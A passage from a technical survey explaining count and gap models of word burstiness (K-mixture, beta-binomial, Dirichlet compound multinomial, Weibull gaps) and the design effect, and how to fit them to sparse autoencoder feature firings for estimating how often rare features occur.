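### Katz's K-mixture

The K-mixture, which Slava Katz proposed to Church and Gale, is the easiest of these models to fit. It assumes that a share 1 − α of documents has no chance of containing the word. Among the rest, the rate varies exponentially, with an average of β. This is a zero-inflated negative binomial with r fixed at 1, and the formula is short:

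P(k) = (1 − α) [k = 0] + (α / (β + 1)) × (β / (β + 1))^k

The bracket [k = 0] equals 1 for a count of zero and 0 otherwise. Both parameters follow from the word's total count f, the number of documents df that contain it, and the number of documents D:

β = f/df − 1

α = (f/D) / β

For "boycott", f/df is 1,009/676, or 1.49, so β is 0.49 and α is 0.024. About 2.4% of stories could have mentioned boycotts, and those stories averaged half a mention each. After any mention, the chance of another is β/(β + 1), which is 33%. The same calculation for "somewhat" gives 3.4%.

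With these figures, the K-mixture predicts that about 223 stories contain "boycott" at least twice, while the Poisson predicts six. Church and Gale found that the K-mixture fitted their data much better than the Poisson. They preferred to fit it with f and df because a few extreme documents can distort an estimate of the variance.

The model needs only two counts, which is convenient when a researcher has a published token rate and can obtain the document rate. But it then assumes that the chance of another occurrence is the same after the first mention as after the tenth. *Improvements of Katz K Mixture Model* (Xu and Umemura, 2014) reports that for content words the real chance is generally lower than this constant after only a few occurrences. Consistent with this, the K-mixture fitted to the "boycott" figures implies a variance of about 0.023, below the actual 0.027, so the real distribution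 has more stories with many mentions.

For a rare word that occurs independently, the formulas give an α of about 2, which can't be a share of documents. The resulting probabilities are still usable, but the division into relevant and irrelevant documents no longer means anything.

Katz (1996), in *Distribution of content words and phrases in text and language modelling*, developed models whose parameters are directly observable, and tested them on technical terms in about 13,000 documents. Sarkar and colleagues describe a version with three probabilities. The word occurs at all with probability p₁, a second time with probability p₂, and again after each later occurrence with probability p₃:

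P(0) = 1 − p₁

P(1) = p₁ (1 − p₂)

P(k) = p₁ p₂ (1 − p₃) p₃^(k − 2) for k of 2 or more

Setting p₂ equal to p₃ gives the K-mixture again. Keeping them separate lets the model fit words that are often mentioned once in passing but recur many times after a second mention. Features may behave like this too, since one weak firing can be an accident and two are less likely to be. Estimating p₃ requires a reasonable number of documents with at least two occurrences, and a rare feature may have hardly any.

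### Documents of different lengths

A conversation can be ten tokens long or a hundred thousand, so a model for features should include length explicitly. The beta-binomial does this. Each document has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters a and b. Each of the document's n tokens is then an occurrence with that probability. The chance of k occurrences is:

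P(k | n) = C(n, k) × B(k + a, n − k + b) / B(a, b)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n, and B is the beta function. The average rate is p = a/(a + b). The sum a + b, called the precision, determines how similar the documents' rates are.

Ahmed, Sheridan and colleagues (2026), in *Common TF-IDF Variants Arise as Key Components in the Test Statistic*, illustrate the role of precision by simulating 100-word documents in which one word makes up 30% of the text on average. At a precision of 100, the word's counts cluster around 30. At a precision of 0.1, nearly every document either consists almost entirely of the word or almost completely lacks it.

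Jansche rewrites the precision as γ = 1/(a + b + 1), which turns the variance of the count into:

n p (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) γ)

The first part is the variance if tokens were independent. γ is the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between two tokens in the same document. Even a small γ greatly increases the variance in long documents. With γ at 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, the variance is about eleven times what it would be under independence. The same factor determines how reliable an estimated frequency is.

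Jansche also gives formulas for estimating p and γ when lengths differ. If document i has xᵢ occurrences in nᵢ tokens:

p̂ = Σxᵢ / Σnᵢ

γ̂ = [Σ(xᵢ − nᵢp̂)² / (p̂(1 − p̂)) − Σnᵢ] / [Σnᵢ² − Σnᵢ]

The numerator compares the squared deviations with what independent tokens would produce, so γ̂ is zero when the two are equal. These estimates were close to those from slower maximum-likelihood fitting, and Jansche used them because the experiments needed up to 400,000 separate models. An SAE with hundreds of thousands of features poses a similar problem.

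Ahmed and colleagues found a problem with a simplified form of the beta-binomial used for bursty words. The simplification applies when a is much less than 1 and b is much greater than 1. Many combinations of a and b fit the simplified form equally well, so it can't be used to determine the precision, and the researchers added a penalty that pulls the precision towards the average document length. The exact beta-binomial doesn't have this problem, though γ may still be very uncertain when the sample is small.

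In their simplified model, the estimate of the parameter a for a bursty word is roughly proportional to the number of documents that contain the word, not to its total count. Once a word has occurred in a document, further occurrences there add little information about how common it is elsewhere.

### One burstiness for every word

The Dirichlet compound multinomial (DCM) extends the beta-binomial to a whole vocabulary at once. A document is a list of counts x_w, one for each word w, which add up to n. Each word has a parameter α_w, and A is the sum of them all:

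P(x) = [n! / Π x_w!] × [Γ(A) / Γ(n + A)] × Π [Γ(x_w + α_w) / Γ(α_w)]

An urn of coloured balls makes this easier to picture. Each colour is a word, and at the start there are α_w balls of each colour, with fractions allowed. To write a document, draw a ball, record its colour, and put it back with one extra ball of the same colour. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. The chance that the next word is w is therefore:

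(α_w + occurrences of w so far) / (A + words so far)

Suppose A is 500 and a rare word starts with 0.05 balls, so that its chance on the first draw is 1 in 10,000. If it is drawn, its chance on the next draw rises to 1.05/501, or about 1 in 480. If the first 500 draws are all other words, its chance falls to 1 in 20,000. So the urn produces both positive and negative adaptation. A value of 500 is realistic, since Ahmed and colleagues cite evidence that the precision for text is commonly in the hundreds.

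The urn also explains part of what Church found. Just after a rare word first occurs, the chance that it occurs again is roughly 1/(A + 1), which hardly depends on the word's frequency.

In *Modeling Word Burstiness Using the Dirichlet Distribution*, Madsen, Kauchak and Elkan (2005) compared the DCM with a multinomial, in which every document draws its words independently from the same fixed distribution. They used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of 18,828 messages from 20 online discussion groups, and removed the 500 most common words. For each group, they trained one model of each kind on 80% of the messages and tested both on the rest.

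They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty per word as the model's predictions. Lower perplexity is better. Over ten random splits, the multinomial averaged 5,311 with a standard deviation of 755, and the DCM averaged 2,609 with a standard deviation of 382. Halving the perplexity saves about one bit per word. Each model covered a single newsgroup, so differences in subject between groups can't explain the gain.

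The improvement in sorting messages into newsgroups was smaller, from 85.3% to 89.0% correct. The DCM also beat the plain multinomial on a collection of company web pages. But when Madsen and colleagues added the best known adjustments to both models, their results did not differ significantly. A crude model of repetition can be good enough to guess a document's topic, but it is much less adequate for estimating the probability of unusual counts, which is what matters for rare behaviours.

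The DCM has only one more degree of freedom than the multinomial, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't represent each word's own burstiness. In beta-binomial terms, every word has the same γ = 1/(A + 1), including "Kennedy" and "except", although Church found very different adaptation for those two words.

*Modelling Word Burstiness in Natural Language* (Cummins, 2017) removes this restriction by changing how many extra balls go into the urn after each draw. Adding none gives the multinomial, and adding one gives the DCM. In Cummins's model, each word has its own number of extra balls. On a collection of 1,033 medical abstracts, perplexity was 2,047 for the multinomial, 1,729 for the DCM and 1,153 for Cummins's model.

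Cummins measured perplexity on the same documents used for fitting, so thousands of extra parameters were bound to lower it. Search results also improved on all three collections tested, which is better evidence. Setting each word's number of extra balls to f/df, instead of fitting it, gave part of the improvement.

Separate models are also preferable for features because hundreds of features can be active at one token, whereas the DCM assumes that exactly one word occupies each position. Under that assumption, if one word becomes more likely, the others must become less likely. A separate beta-binomial for each feature avoids the assumption and allows each feature its own γ.

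### Using the gaps between occurrences

Count models ignore order, so they treat a document with ten mentions in one paragraph the same as one with ten mentions spread over fifty pages. The Pólya urn has this limitation too, because it gives every ordering of the same draws the same probability. Pierrehumbert (2012), in *Burstiness of Verbs and Derived Nouns*, adds that when text has no natural division into documents, results from count models can depend heavily on how researchers divide it.

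Gap models use the number of words w from one occurrence to the next. If occurrences were independent, the gaps would follow an exponential distribution, with short gaps the most common and no memory of the past. Sarkar and colleagues mix two exponentials, one with a long average gap g₁ and one with a short average gap g₂:

density(w) = (p/g₁) e^(−w/g₁) + ((1 − p)/g₂) e^(−w/g₂)

The long gap reflects how rare the word is when it hasn't occurred recently, and the short gap reflects how quickly it recurs within a burst. The weight of the long gaps is p. The model uses only g₁ for the wait until the first occurrence in a document.

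The end of a document cuts off the gap after a word's last occurrence, so the gap's full length is unknown. Sarkar and colleagues treat this gap as censored, using a technique from clinical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study stops. If 300 words follow the last occurrence, the model uses the probability that the gap exceeds 300. It treats a document without the word in the same way, as a gap longer than the whole document.

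They fitted the model to a random 1% of AP stories:

| Word | Long average gap | Short average gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 17 | 16 | 1.03 |
| except | 21,552 | 8,496 | 2.5 |
| somewhat | 75,245 | 4,350 | 17 |
| Kennedy | 14,641 | 99 | 148 |
| boycott | 105,630 | 111 | 955 |
| Noriega | 86,281 | 57 | 1,517 |

The ordering agrees with Church's results. It also separates "boycott" from "somewhat", even though the two words have fairly similar long gaps. But the exact values for rare words are doubtful. "Boycott" occurs in fewer than 1% of AP stories, so a 1% sample contains little evidence about it. The fitted weight of its short gaps was only 2%, which is hard to reconcile with the 33% chance of a further mention that Church and Gale's counts imply.

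A Weibull distribution describes the gaps with a single curve. In the form that Lijffijt, Papapetrou and colleagues, in *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora using Inter-arrival Times and Bootstrapping*, use, with shape c and scale g, its density is:

density(w) = (c/g) (w/g)^(c − 1) e^(−(w/g)^c)

When c is 1, this is the exponential distribution, and a lower c means a burstier word. The chance that the word occurs now, given that it hasn't occurred for w words, is proportional to w^(c − 1). In the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words, c was 0.93 for the word "for" and 0.57 for "I". So "I" is about seven times as likely to occur 10 words after its last occurrence as 1,000 words after it. The word "for" is only 1.4 times as likely.

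Pierrehumbert describes an earlier study with Altmann and Motter of 2,128 words in a Usenet forum about evolution and creationism. Each word's frequency fixed the average gap between its occurrences, so c was the only free parameter, and the median fit accounted for 99.3% of the variance. A word's type of meaning predicted its burstiness better than its frequency did. Names such as "Darwin" were typically burstier than logical words such as "hence", which supports Church's finding by a different method. Every word in the study occurred at least 10,000 times, so the study doesn't show that a Weibull distribution would fit a rare word.

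Lijffijt and colleagues tested how well gaps predict counts. For a 2,000-word text, they calculated how many times a word must occur before its frequency is surprising at the 1% level:

| Method | for | I |
|---|---|---|
| Independent occurrences | 29 | 29 |
| Weibull gaps | 30 | 48 |
| Observed gaps, drawn at random | 31 | 57 |
| Whole texts, drawn at random | 37 | 110 |

"For" and "I" are almost equally common, so the independent model treats them alike. Both gap methods raise the threshold for "I", but only to about half the level obtained from whole texts. This is probably because they draw each gap separately, so a long gap effectively ends the burst. But a person telling their own story will use "I" again after a long description of something else. A model of gaps alone can miss that some documents use "I" more than others throughout, a difference the beta-binomial includes.

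Gaps also depend on how the boundaries between texts are treated. Lijffijt and colleagues joined the texts of the British National Corpus end to end in random order, so some long gaps ran from one text into another. Unrelated conversations have no meaningful order, so the censoring method of Sarkar and colleagues is a better starting point for them. Features can also fire on many tokens in a row, whereas a word rarely follows itself directly, so it may be necessary to treat each unbroken run of firings as one occurrence before fitting any of these curves.

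The choice of model therefore depends on the question and on which counts are available:

| Question | Suitable model or measure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does one occurrence make another more likely? | Adaptation | Documents with at least one and at least two occurrences, or presence in each half |
| What would independent occurrence look like? | Poisson | Total count and number of documents |
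| Are there two distinct kinds of document? | Two-Poisson | Count in every document |
| How many documents of similar length will have k occurrences? | Negative binomial | Average and variance of the counts |
| For how many documents is the concept off topic? | Zero-inflated model | Count in every document |
| How likely are repeats, if only summary figures are available? | K-mixture | Total count, document count and number of documents |
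| How alike are tokens in documents of different lengths? | Beta-binomial | Count and length of every document |
| How probable is a document's whole set of word counts? | Dirichlet compound multinomial | Counts of all words in every document |
| How soon does the next occurrence follow within a burst? | Mixture of two exponentials | Position of every occurrence and document lengths |
| How quickly does the chance of recurrence fade? | Weibull gaps | Position of every occurrence in a long text |

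## Fitting a burstiness model to a feature

Researchers can apply the models built for words to a feature as soon as they have a count for each document. Getting that count takes more decisions than it does for a word, and each decision can change how bursty the feature looks. The procedure is:

1. Fix the document unit. If a monitor will flag conversations, count by conversation, so that the fitted model describes what people will review.
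2. Remove duplicates. Keep one copy of each document, and look for near copies as well as exact ones.
3. Choose a firing cutoff.
4. Count the firings in every document, and record its length even if the count is zero.
5. Tabulate the number of documents D, the total firings f, the number of documents with at least one firing (df₁) and the number with at least two (df₂).
6. Compute adaptation as df₂/df₁.
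7. Fit a model to the counts.
8. Check the fit on documents that played no part in it.
9. Repeat the count and the fit at a lower and a higher cutoff.

Runs of consecutive firings can inflate df₂/df₁, making a feature look adaptive when its concept came up only once. Counting each run as a single firing avoids this, and so does splitting each document into halves, unless a run crosses the middle. If feature B's 50 firings per document came in ten runs of five, counting each run once would lower the K-mixture's estimate of the chance of a further firing from 98% to 90%.

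Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) already compute part of the table in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which uses features to find differences between collections of text, such as two chatbots' answers to the same questions. They define a feature's frequency as the share of documents in which more than one token activates it, which is df₂/D. This rule filters out a lot of scattered firing: feature A's frequency would be 0.47% instead of 9.5%, while B's would stay close to 0.2%. Their software accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so they analysed only texts within that limit. Anyone with longer conversations would have to split them, which changes what counts as a document.

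### Choosing the cutoff

Features differ in how strongly they typically activate, so a single cutoff for all of them would be strict for some and lenient for others. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, give each feature its own. Their Mechanistic Topic Models look for the themes in a collection of documents by grouping features instead of words. The count for feature i in document d is:

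c(d, i) = number of tokens in d where the activation of i exceeds qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the 80th percentile of the feature's nonzero activations in the text used to train the SAE. Counting only the strongest fifth of these activations removes many weak ones that have little to do with the concept.

The counts clearly retain information about a document's topic. A language model judge preferred the feature-based topics to those from the matching word-based method in 42 of 48 comparisons. But these comparisons don't test whether the counts follow any particular distribution. The 80% figure isn't tied to a feature's meaning, so it would be sensible to read examples at several activation strengths before choosing a cutoff for a safety-relevant feature.

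The rule would affect A and B differently. Suppose a firing's strength is independent of which document it is in, so that the rule keeps a random fifth of the firings. Both token rates fall to 0.002%. A's document rate falls almost fivefold, from 9.5% to 2.0%, because most of its documents had only one firing. Most of B's documents have many firings, so under the K-mixture its document rate only falls from 0.2% to about 0.19%. B's average number of firings per document with a firing drops from 50 to about 11, and the estimated chance of another firing drops from 98% to 91%. Both drop because there are fewer firings to count, even though the firings are just as clustered as before. So it would be misleading to compare one feature's adaptation at a cutoff of zero with another's at the 80th percentile.

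The K-mixture's α and the negative binomial's r don't have this problem if a higher cutoff removes firings at random, because the rate in every document then shrinks by the same factor. If they do change a lot, the weak firings are distributed differently from the strong ones. The feature described earlier, whose weak firings are spread like A's and whose strong firings are concentrated like B's, has an α of 0.19 at a cutoff of zero and 0.002 once the weak firings are gone. Detecting such differences is the main reason to repeat the fit at several cutoffs.

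### Feature B under three models

B has an average of 0.1 firings per document and a document rate of 0.2%. These two figures are enough to fit a K-mixture:

β = 50 − 1 = 49

α = 0.1 / 49 ≈ 0.00204

After any firing, the chance of another firing is 49/50, or 98%. The variance of the count is α(β + 2β²) − (αβ)², or about 9.9.

A negative binomial can match the same two figures if rs = 0.1, the average, and (1 + s)^(−r) = 0.998, the share of documents with no firings. These equations have no simple formula for r and s, but solving them numerically gives r ≈ 0.000355 and s ≈ 282. The chance of exactly one firing is then about 0.035%. Since 0.2% of documents have at least one firing, about 82% of those have at least two. The variance is 0.1 + 0.1²/0.000355, or about 28.

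So two reasonable models, given identical data, disagree almost threefold about the variance. Here is what each predicts for a million documents, 2,000 of which contain B:

| Firings in the document | K-mixture | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 353 |
| 2 to 10 | 326 | 672 |
| 11 to 50 | 906 | 509 |
| 51 to 200 | 693 | 336 |
| More than 200 | 35 | 130 |

Among documents with at least one firing, the median number of firings is 35 under the K-mixture and 10 under the negative binomial, which compensates by giving a few documents hundreds of firings. The negative binomial also predicts that about two documents per million will have more than 1,000 firings, although no document has more than 1,000 tokens.

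The beta-binomial can't have that problem because it includes the document's length. Matching it to the same figures gives a ≈ 0.00034 and b ≈ 3.43. The chance of a second firing is then 83% and the variance is about 23, so the beta-binomial is much closer to the negative binomial than to the K-mixture.

Without a model, the token rate and document rate barely constrain the variance or the chance of a second firing. If B fired exactly 50 times in each of its documents, the variance would be 5 and all of those documents would have a second firing. If it fired once in most of them and on all 1,000 tokens in the rest, the variance would be 98 and only 5% would have a second firing. The table should therefore include df₂, one extra number that distinguishes cases the two rates cannot.

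### Documents of unequal length

The K-mixture has no term for document length. It can still be used if documents are first sorted into bands of similar length, but a rare feature may fire too few times to fit the model within each band.

A negative binomial can include length as an offset. A document's expected count is then its own rate multiplied by its number of tokens. *Modeling clustered frequency data II*, a blog post about statistics for language research, shows how much this can matter. *Modeling clustered frequency data II* (2025) compares how often 56 British speakers aged 70 or over used the word "actually" in recorded conversations:

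| Uses per thousand words | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All words pooled | 2.84 | 0.77 |
| Average of the speakers' own rates | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Negative binomial with offset | 1.28 | 1.31 |

Women used the word nearly four times as often as men in the pooled data, but the difference disappears when the model includes a separate rate for each speaker. One man who rarely used the word contributed 53% of all the men's words, and the two most talkative women used it more than any of the others. A few very long agent runs could distort a comparison between two groups of transcripts in the same way.

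The offset also assumes that doubling a document's length doubles its expected number of firings, mostly by adding firings to documents that would have had some anyway. This may be wrong for features. With B's fitted values, doubling the length from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the document rate only from 0.2% to 0.22%. That is reasonable for a long article on one subject, but if a long chat is two unrelated chats joined together, its document rate should be nearly 0.4%. A table of document rates by length would show which case is closer to the data.

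Short documents need some care, because a feature may not have had time to fire. Jansche handles this with a zero-inflated binomial, in which a share z of documents are off topic and the rest have a firing probability p at every token:

P(0 | n) = z + (1 − z)(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, as it is on average in B's documents, an on-topic message of 20 tokens has a 36% chance of having no firings. With 200 tokens, the chance is about 1 in 28,000. A 20-token message with no firings is therefore not clear evidence that the subject is absent.

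### Checking the fit

The usual check is to fit a model on some documents and measure how much probability it assigns to others. *Deviance-style normalization for jointly overdispersed counts* (2026) does this for whole vocabularies, with an 80/20 split of each collection. On 20 Newsgroups, the average log-likelihood per word was −3.413 for the Dirichlet compound multinomial and −4.379 for the multinomial. The difference of 0.966 means the bursty model assigned held-out words about 2.6 times as much probability on average, a somewhat larger gain than Madsen and colleagues found on the same newsgroups.

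An overall score like this is less useful for a single rare feature, because nearly every document has a count of zero and the three fits to B all give zero the same probability. It is better to compare the observed and predicted numbers in each band for only the documents where the feature fires, as in the table for B.

Distinguishing the models may not take many documents. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 20 in which B fires. If none of the 20 had exactly one firing, that would favour the K-mixture by about 32 to 1, because the chance of this is 67% under the K-mixture and 2% under the negative binomial.

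An 80/20 split would leave only four of those 20 documents for the check. It is better to divide the collection into five parts and hold out each in turn, so that every document is used in the check. Documents from the same user or source should stay in the same part. Otherwise the model will be tested on conversations that closely resemble the ones it was fitted to, which will inflate its score.

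If both models predict single firings badly but larger counts well, a natural next choice is Katz's version with one probability for the second occurrence and another for later ones. Its p₂ is df₂/df₁.

### A test for burstiness

Ahmed and colleagues propose a statistic for a narrower question, which is whether a word is burstier than independent occurrence would produce. It compares how well two models explain the counts:

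λ = 2 × (log-likelihood of the beta-binomial − log-likelihood of the binomial)

The binomial models independent occurrence, and the beta-binomial is their simplified version with a penalty on the precision. They were mainly interested in TF-IDF, a formula that search engines have long used to pick out the words that characterise a document. It multiplies a word's count in the document by log(D/df), where D is the total number of documents and df is the number that contain the word.

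When Ahmed and colleagues expanded λ, two variants of TF-IDF appeared among its main terms. Summed over all documents, they are:

f log(N/f) − df log(D/df)

Here N is the total number of tokens, and λ contains twice this difference. The first part depends only on the total count, so it is the same for A and B, about 921,000 per million documents. The second part, which is subtracted, is about 224,000 for A and 12,400 for B. It is smaller for B because B fires in fewer documents. This supports Church and Gale's older idea of using log(D/df) to measure how far a word departs from the Poisson distribution.

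In a simulated collection with 250 words, λ had a correlation of 0.93 with the words' total TF-IDF. Sorting newsgroup messages by topic was 80% accurate when words were weighted by a score based on λ, compared with 81% for TF-IDF.

λ doesn't come with a p-value. Ahmed and colleagues suggest a parametric bootstrap, which would work as follows for a feature. Simulate many collections in which the feature fires independently at its observed token rate, in documents of the same lengths as the real ones. Compute λ for each, and see how often it is as large as the real value. This could be useful for a feature with only a handful of firings. For a feature like B there is little doubt that the firings are clustered, and a tiny p-value wouldn't help to choose between the K-mixture and the negative binomial.

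The penalty is a bigger obstacle to using the method on features, because it favours a precision near the average document length. That is reasonable for words, since *Deviance-style normalization* reports precisions of 125 to 330 for three collections of newsgroup messages and news. But the exact beta-binomial fit to B has a precision of about 3.4, while the formula from Ahmed and colleagues would give about 900 with the settings they used. λ may still be a good score for ranking features, but the parameters behind it shouldn't be used to predict counts.

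Even an accurate estimate of the precision is a poor measure of burstiness by itself. In exact beta-binomial fits to 20 Newsgroups, Ahmed and colleagues found a = 0.0021 and b = 128 for "ambulance", and a = 5.22 and b = 93 for "the". The precisions, a + b, are similar, but one occurrence of "ambulance" makes the word about 470 times as likely at the next position, while one occurrence of "the" makes it only 1.2 times as likely. The difference comes from a, which is tiny for a word that is absent from most documents.

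### Where features differ from words

A feature's activation varies in strength, whereas a word is either present or absent. To deal with this, Zheng and colleagues apply a cutoff and count the activations above it, while search engine researchers add up the activations.

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the activations of models that search engines use to match questions with documents. They then treated the features as a vocabulary. For each document, they summed each feature's activations over all tokens, took the square root, and used the result in place of a word count in BM25, a standard search formula closely related to TF-IDF. On a benchmark of 15 search tasks, this raised one model's average score from 0.415 to 0.474 and another's from 0.521 to 0.526, but lowered a third's from 0.547 to 0.500. The method needed no training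 on search examples.

These features resemble words in that their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. The fit is imperfect because a group of the most common features fires in a very large share of documents. More than half of the features responded to broad topics such as archaeology or software development, a third to particular words, and about a tenth to narrow concepts such as buying. The topical features are the most likely to be bursty. However, the Zipf fit is not evidence that features cluster within documents as words do, because Zipf's law describes totals over the whole collection, and A and B have the same total.

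BM25 allows for bursts because each repetition adds less to the score than the one before. With the settings in *Visual Words Meet BM25* (Han, Park and Seo, 2026), a similar study of images, a count of 50 in a document of average length scores only 2.4 times as much as a count of 1. This may partly explain why the formula works for features.

Han and colleagues call summed activations mathematically equivalent to a word count, while Clavié and colleagues consider the two fundamentally different and therefore take the square root. For burstiness, Clavié and colleagues are right, because a sum of 10 can come from ten activations of 1 or from one activation of 10, and only the first is a burst. The Poisson, the negative binomial and the K-mixture also assign probabilities only to whole numbers. Fitting them therefore requires a cutoff for when an activation counts as an occurrence, even though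 ranking search results doesn't.

Han and colleagues also give an example of what happens without a cutoff. Their model divides an image into 729 patches, and their SAE allows only 16 active features per patch. Even so, about 3,100 of the 18,432 features were active somewhere in the image, many of them by chance and in only a few patches. The researchers kept only the 16 features with the largest summed activations. A long conversation has many more tokens than an image has patches, so with a cutoff of zero, chance activations may account for most of a feature's document rate.

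A feature can fire at most once per token, which is why Zheng and colleagues use a binomial distribution in one version of their method. The beta-binomial has the same upper limit and also lets the firing rate vary between documents, so it is probably the best default for features.

A word's count goes up only when the writer uses the word again, but a feature's count can also go up because the model is still carrying earlier context forward, as the persistence experiments suggested. A single alarming sentence might then produce 50 firings over the next few paragraphs. The K-mixture would give a 98% chance of a further firing, which would describe the feature correctly but wouldn't show that the user or the model kept returning to the subject. One way to tell these cases apart is to process the second half of each document on its own, as Wang and colleagues did with their chunks. If the feature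 fires there much less often than in the full document, carried-over context probably accounts for much of the burst.

Finally, an SAE may split one concept over several features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses concepts that vary continuously, which an SAE could represent with many features, each covering a small region. The paper leaves open whether real SAEs do this to a harmful extent, though the SAEs in one set of its toy experiments did not.

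If splitting does happen, its effect on the counts depends on how the firings are divided. Suppose five features share the firings of B. If the firings within each document are spread evenly across the five, each feature fires about ten times in the same 0.2% of documents and looks less bursty than B. If each feature instead covers one variety of the subject, it still fires 50 times per document, but in only 1 document in 2,500. Adaptation is then unaffected, but the concept looks five times rarer than it is. To guard against both errors, researchers can group features that have similar directions or meanings, count a token once if any feature in the group fires on it, and repeat the fit for the group.

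No study appears to have fitted any of these word models to safety-relevant features. Researchers usually choose such features by how well they separate harmful text from harmless text. For example, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) ranks them by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation reveals about whether a response is harmful. The closest work on persistence is the prompt-injection study by Luo and colleagues, which doesn't count firings per document. The values of β, r and γ for a real deception or cyberattack feature are therefore unknown, and B's values are only illustrative.

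## Estimating how often a feature fires

Suppose a researcher runs a model on 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and features A and B each fire about 1,000 times. The best estimate of the token rate is 0.01% for both. On 10,000 new documents, A would probably fire between 940 and 1,060 times, but B could easily fire 600 or 1,400 times.

The usual formula for the margin of error of a percentage gives the same result for both features, because it treats every token as independent evidence. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, and their correction also works for tokens.

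### The design effect

Let p be the token rate and m the number of tokens in a document. Whether the feature fires at a given token is a yes-or-no outcome with variance p(1 − p). Two different tokens from the same document have an intraclass correlation of ρ (γ in the beta-binomial model), so their covariance is ρp(1 − p). The variance of a document's count is the sum of the m variances and the covariances of all m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

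Var(count) = m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) ρ p(1 − p)

= m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in brackets, which already appeared in Jansche's variance formula, is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. If nearby tokens are more alike than distant ones, ρ is the average correlation over all pairs.

Dividing the number of tokens n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tokens that would be equally informative:

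n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For rare features, the design effect is almost equal to the variance-to-mean ratio of the counts per document. The mean count is mp, and dividing the variance by it gives (1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where 1 − p is almost exactly 1. We can therefore estimate the design effect from a table of counts per document, without examining pairs of tokens.

For B, the K-mixture's variance of 9.9 gives:

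| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected firings in 10,000 documents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Variance of the count per document | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Design effect | 1 | 99 |
| Intraclass correlation ρ | 0 | 0.098 |
| Relative standard error of the token rate | 3.2% | 31% |
| Equivalent number of independent firings | 1,000 | 10 |

The relative standard error is √(variance / number of documents) divided by the average count per document. A count of k independent events has a relative standard error of 1/√k, so about ten independent firings would give 31%.

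About 20 of the documents contain B. If B fired exactly 50 times in each of them, its 1,000 firings would be equivalent to about 20 independent ones. But the counts vary widely, which roughly doubles the variance and reduces that number to about 10. To estimate B's rate as precisely as A's, the researcher would need about a million documents.

### How large the correlation can be

Most measurements of ρ for language models concern test questions and repeated answers, not features. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. Models tend to get all the questions from a rule right or all of them wrong, so the benchmark provides only as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions.

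In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models rate each answer as correct or incorrect ten times. On the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Clustering can also be slight. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) looked at nine pairs of closely ranked models and measured whether the gap between their scores depended on the subject of the question. It usually didn't, but there were exceptions:

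| Cluster | Size | ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from one rule (*DiagnosticIQ*) | 45 | 0.90 | 40 |
| Ratings of one answer (Zhang and Martinez) | 10 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 5.5 to 9.4 |
| Questions on one subject, median pair (*Resolution Diagnostics*) | 859 | 0.001 | 1.9 |
| Questions on one subject, most clustered pair | 859 | 0.036 | 31.5 |
| Tokens in one document, feature B (calculated) | 1,000 | 0.098 | 99 |

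As m grows with ρ fixed, a cluster's effective size approaches an upper limit of 1/ρ. For B, this limit is about ten tokens, and a 1,000-token document almost reaches it.

The value of ρ depends on the cutoff for firing. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows this with 14,041 sentences from 946 news documents, with each sentence scored by a model that recognises names. Noonan repeatedly drew whole documents totalling about 1,000 sentences and used them to set a cutoff. The sample was equivalent to about 217 independent sentences when the cutoff was the median score, and about 621 when it was the 95th percentile.

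In another of Noonan's examples, the scores for questions about the same paragraph had a correlation of almost exactly zero, but indicators of whether each score exceeded the 90th percentile had a correlation of 0.064. Researchers should therefore compute ρ from firings at the chosen cutoff, not from activation strength.

A smaller design effect doesn't always mean a better estimate. If a stricter cutoff removed four-fifths of B's firings at random, ρ would fall to about 0.02 and the design effect to about 21. The effective number of tokens would rise almost fivefold, but only 200 firings would remain, still equivalent to about ten independent firings (200/21).

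### Reporting a realistic margin of error

The easiest remedy is to report the document rate next to the token rate. If the documents are independent, the usual confidence interval formulas for percentages apply to the document rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compared several of these formulas in simulations and found that the Wilson interval was much more reliable than the textbook one for percentages near 0% or 100% in small samples. If B appears in 20 of 10,000 documents, the 95% Wilson interval for its document rate is 0.13% to 0.31%.

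B's document rate has a relative standard error of 22%, lower than the 31% for its token rate, because repeat firings within a document don't affect the document rate.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) counted features this way in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, where they looked for emotion-related features in a model that generates speech. They counted a feature as active in a sentence if it fired at any token, reasoning that an emotion usually lasts for the whole utterance and that single tokens are noisy. They then selected the features that were active more often in emotional sentences than in neutral ones with the same words and speaker. Adjusting these features produced the intended emotion more reliably than adjusting features chosen by token counts or activation strength.

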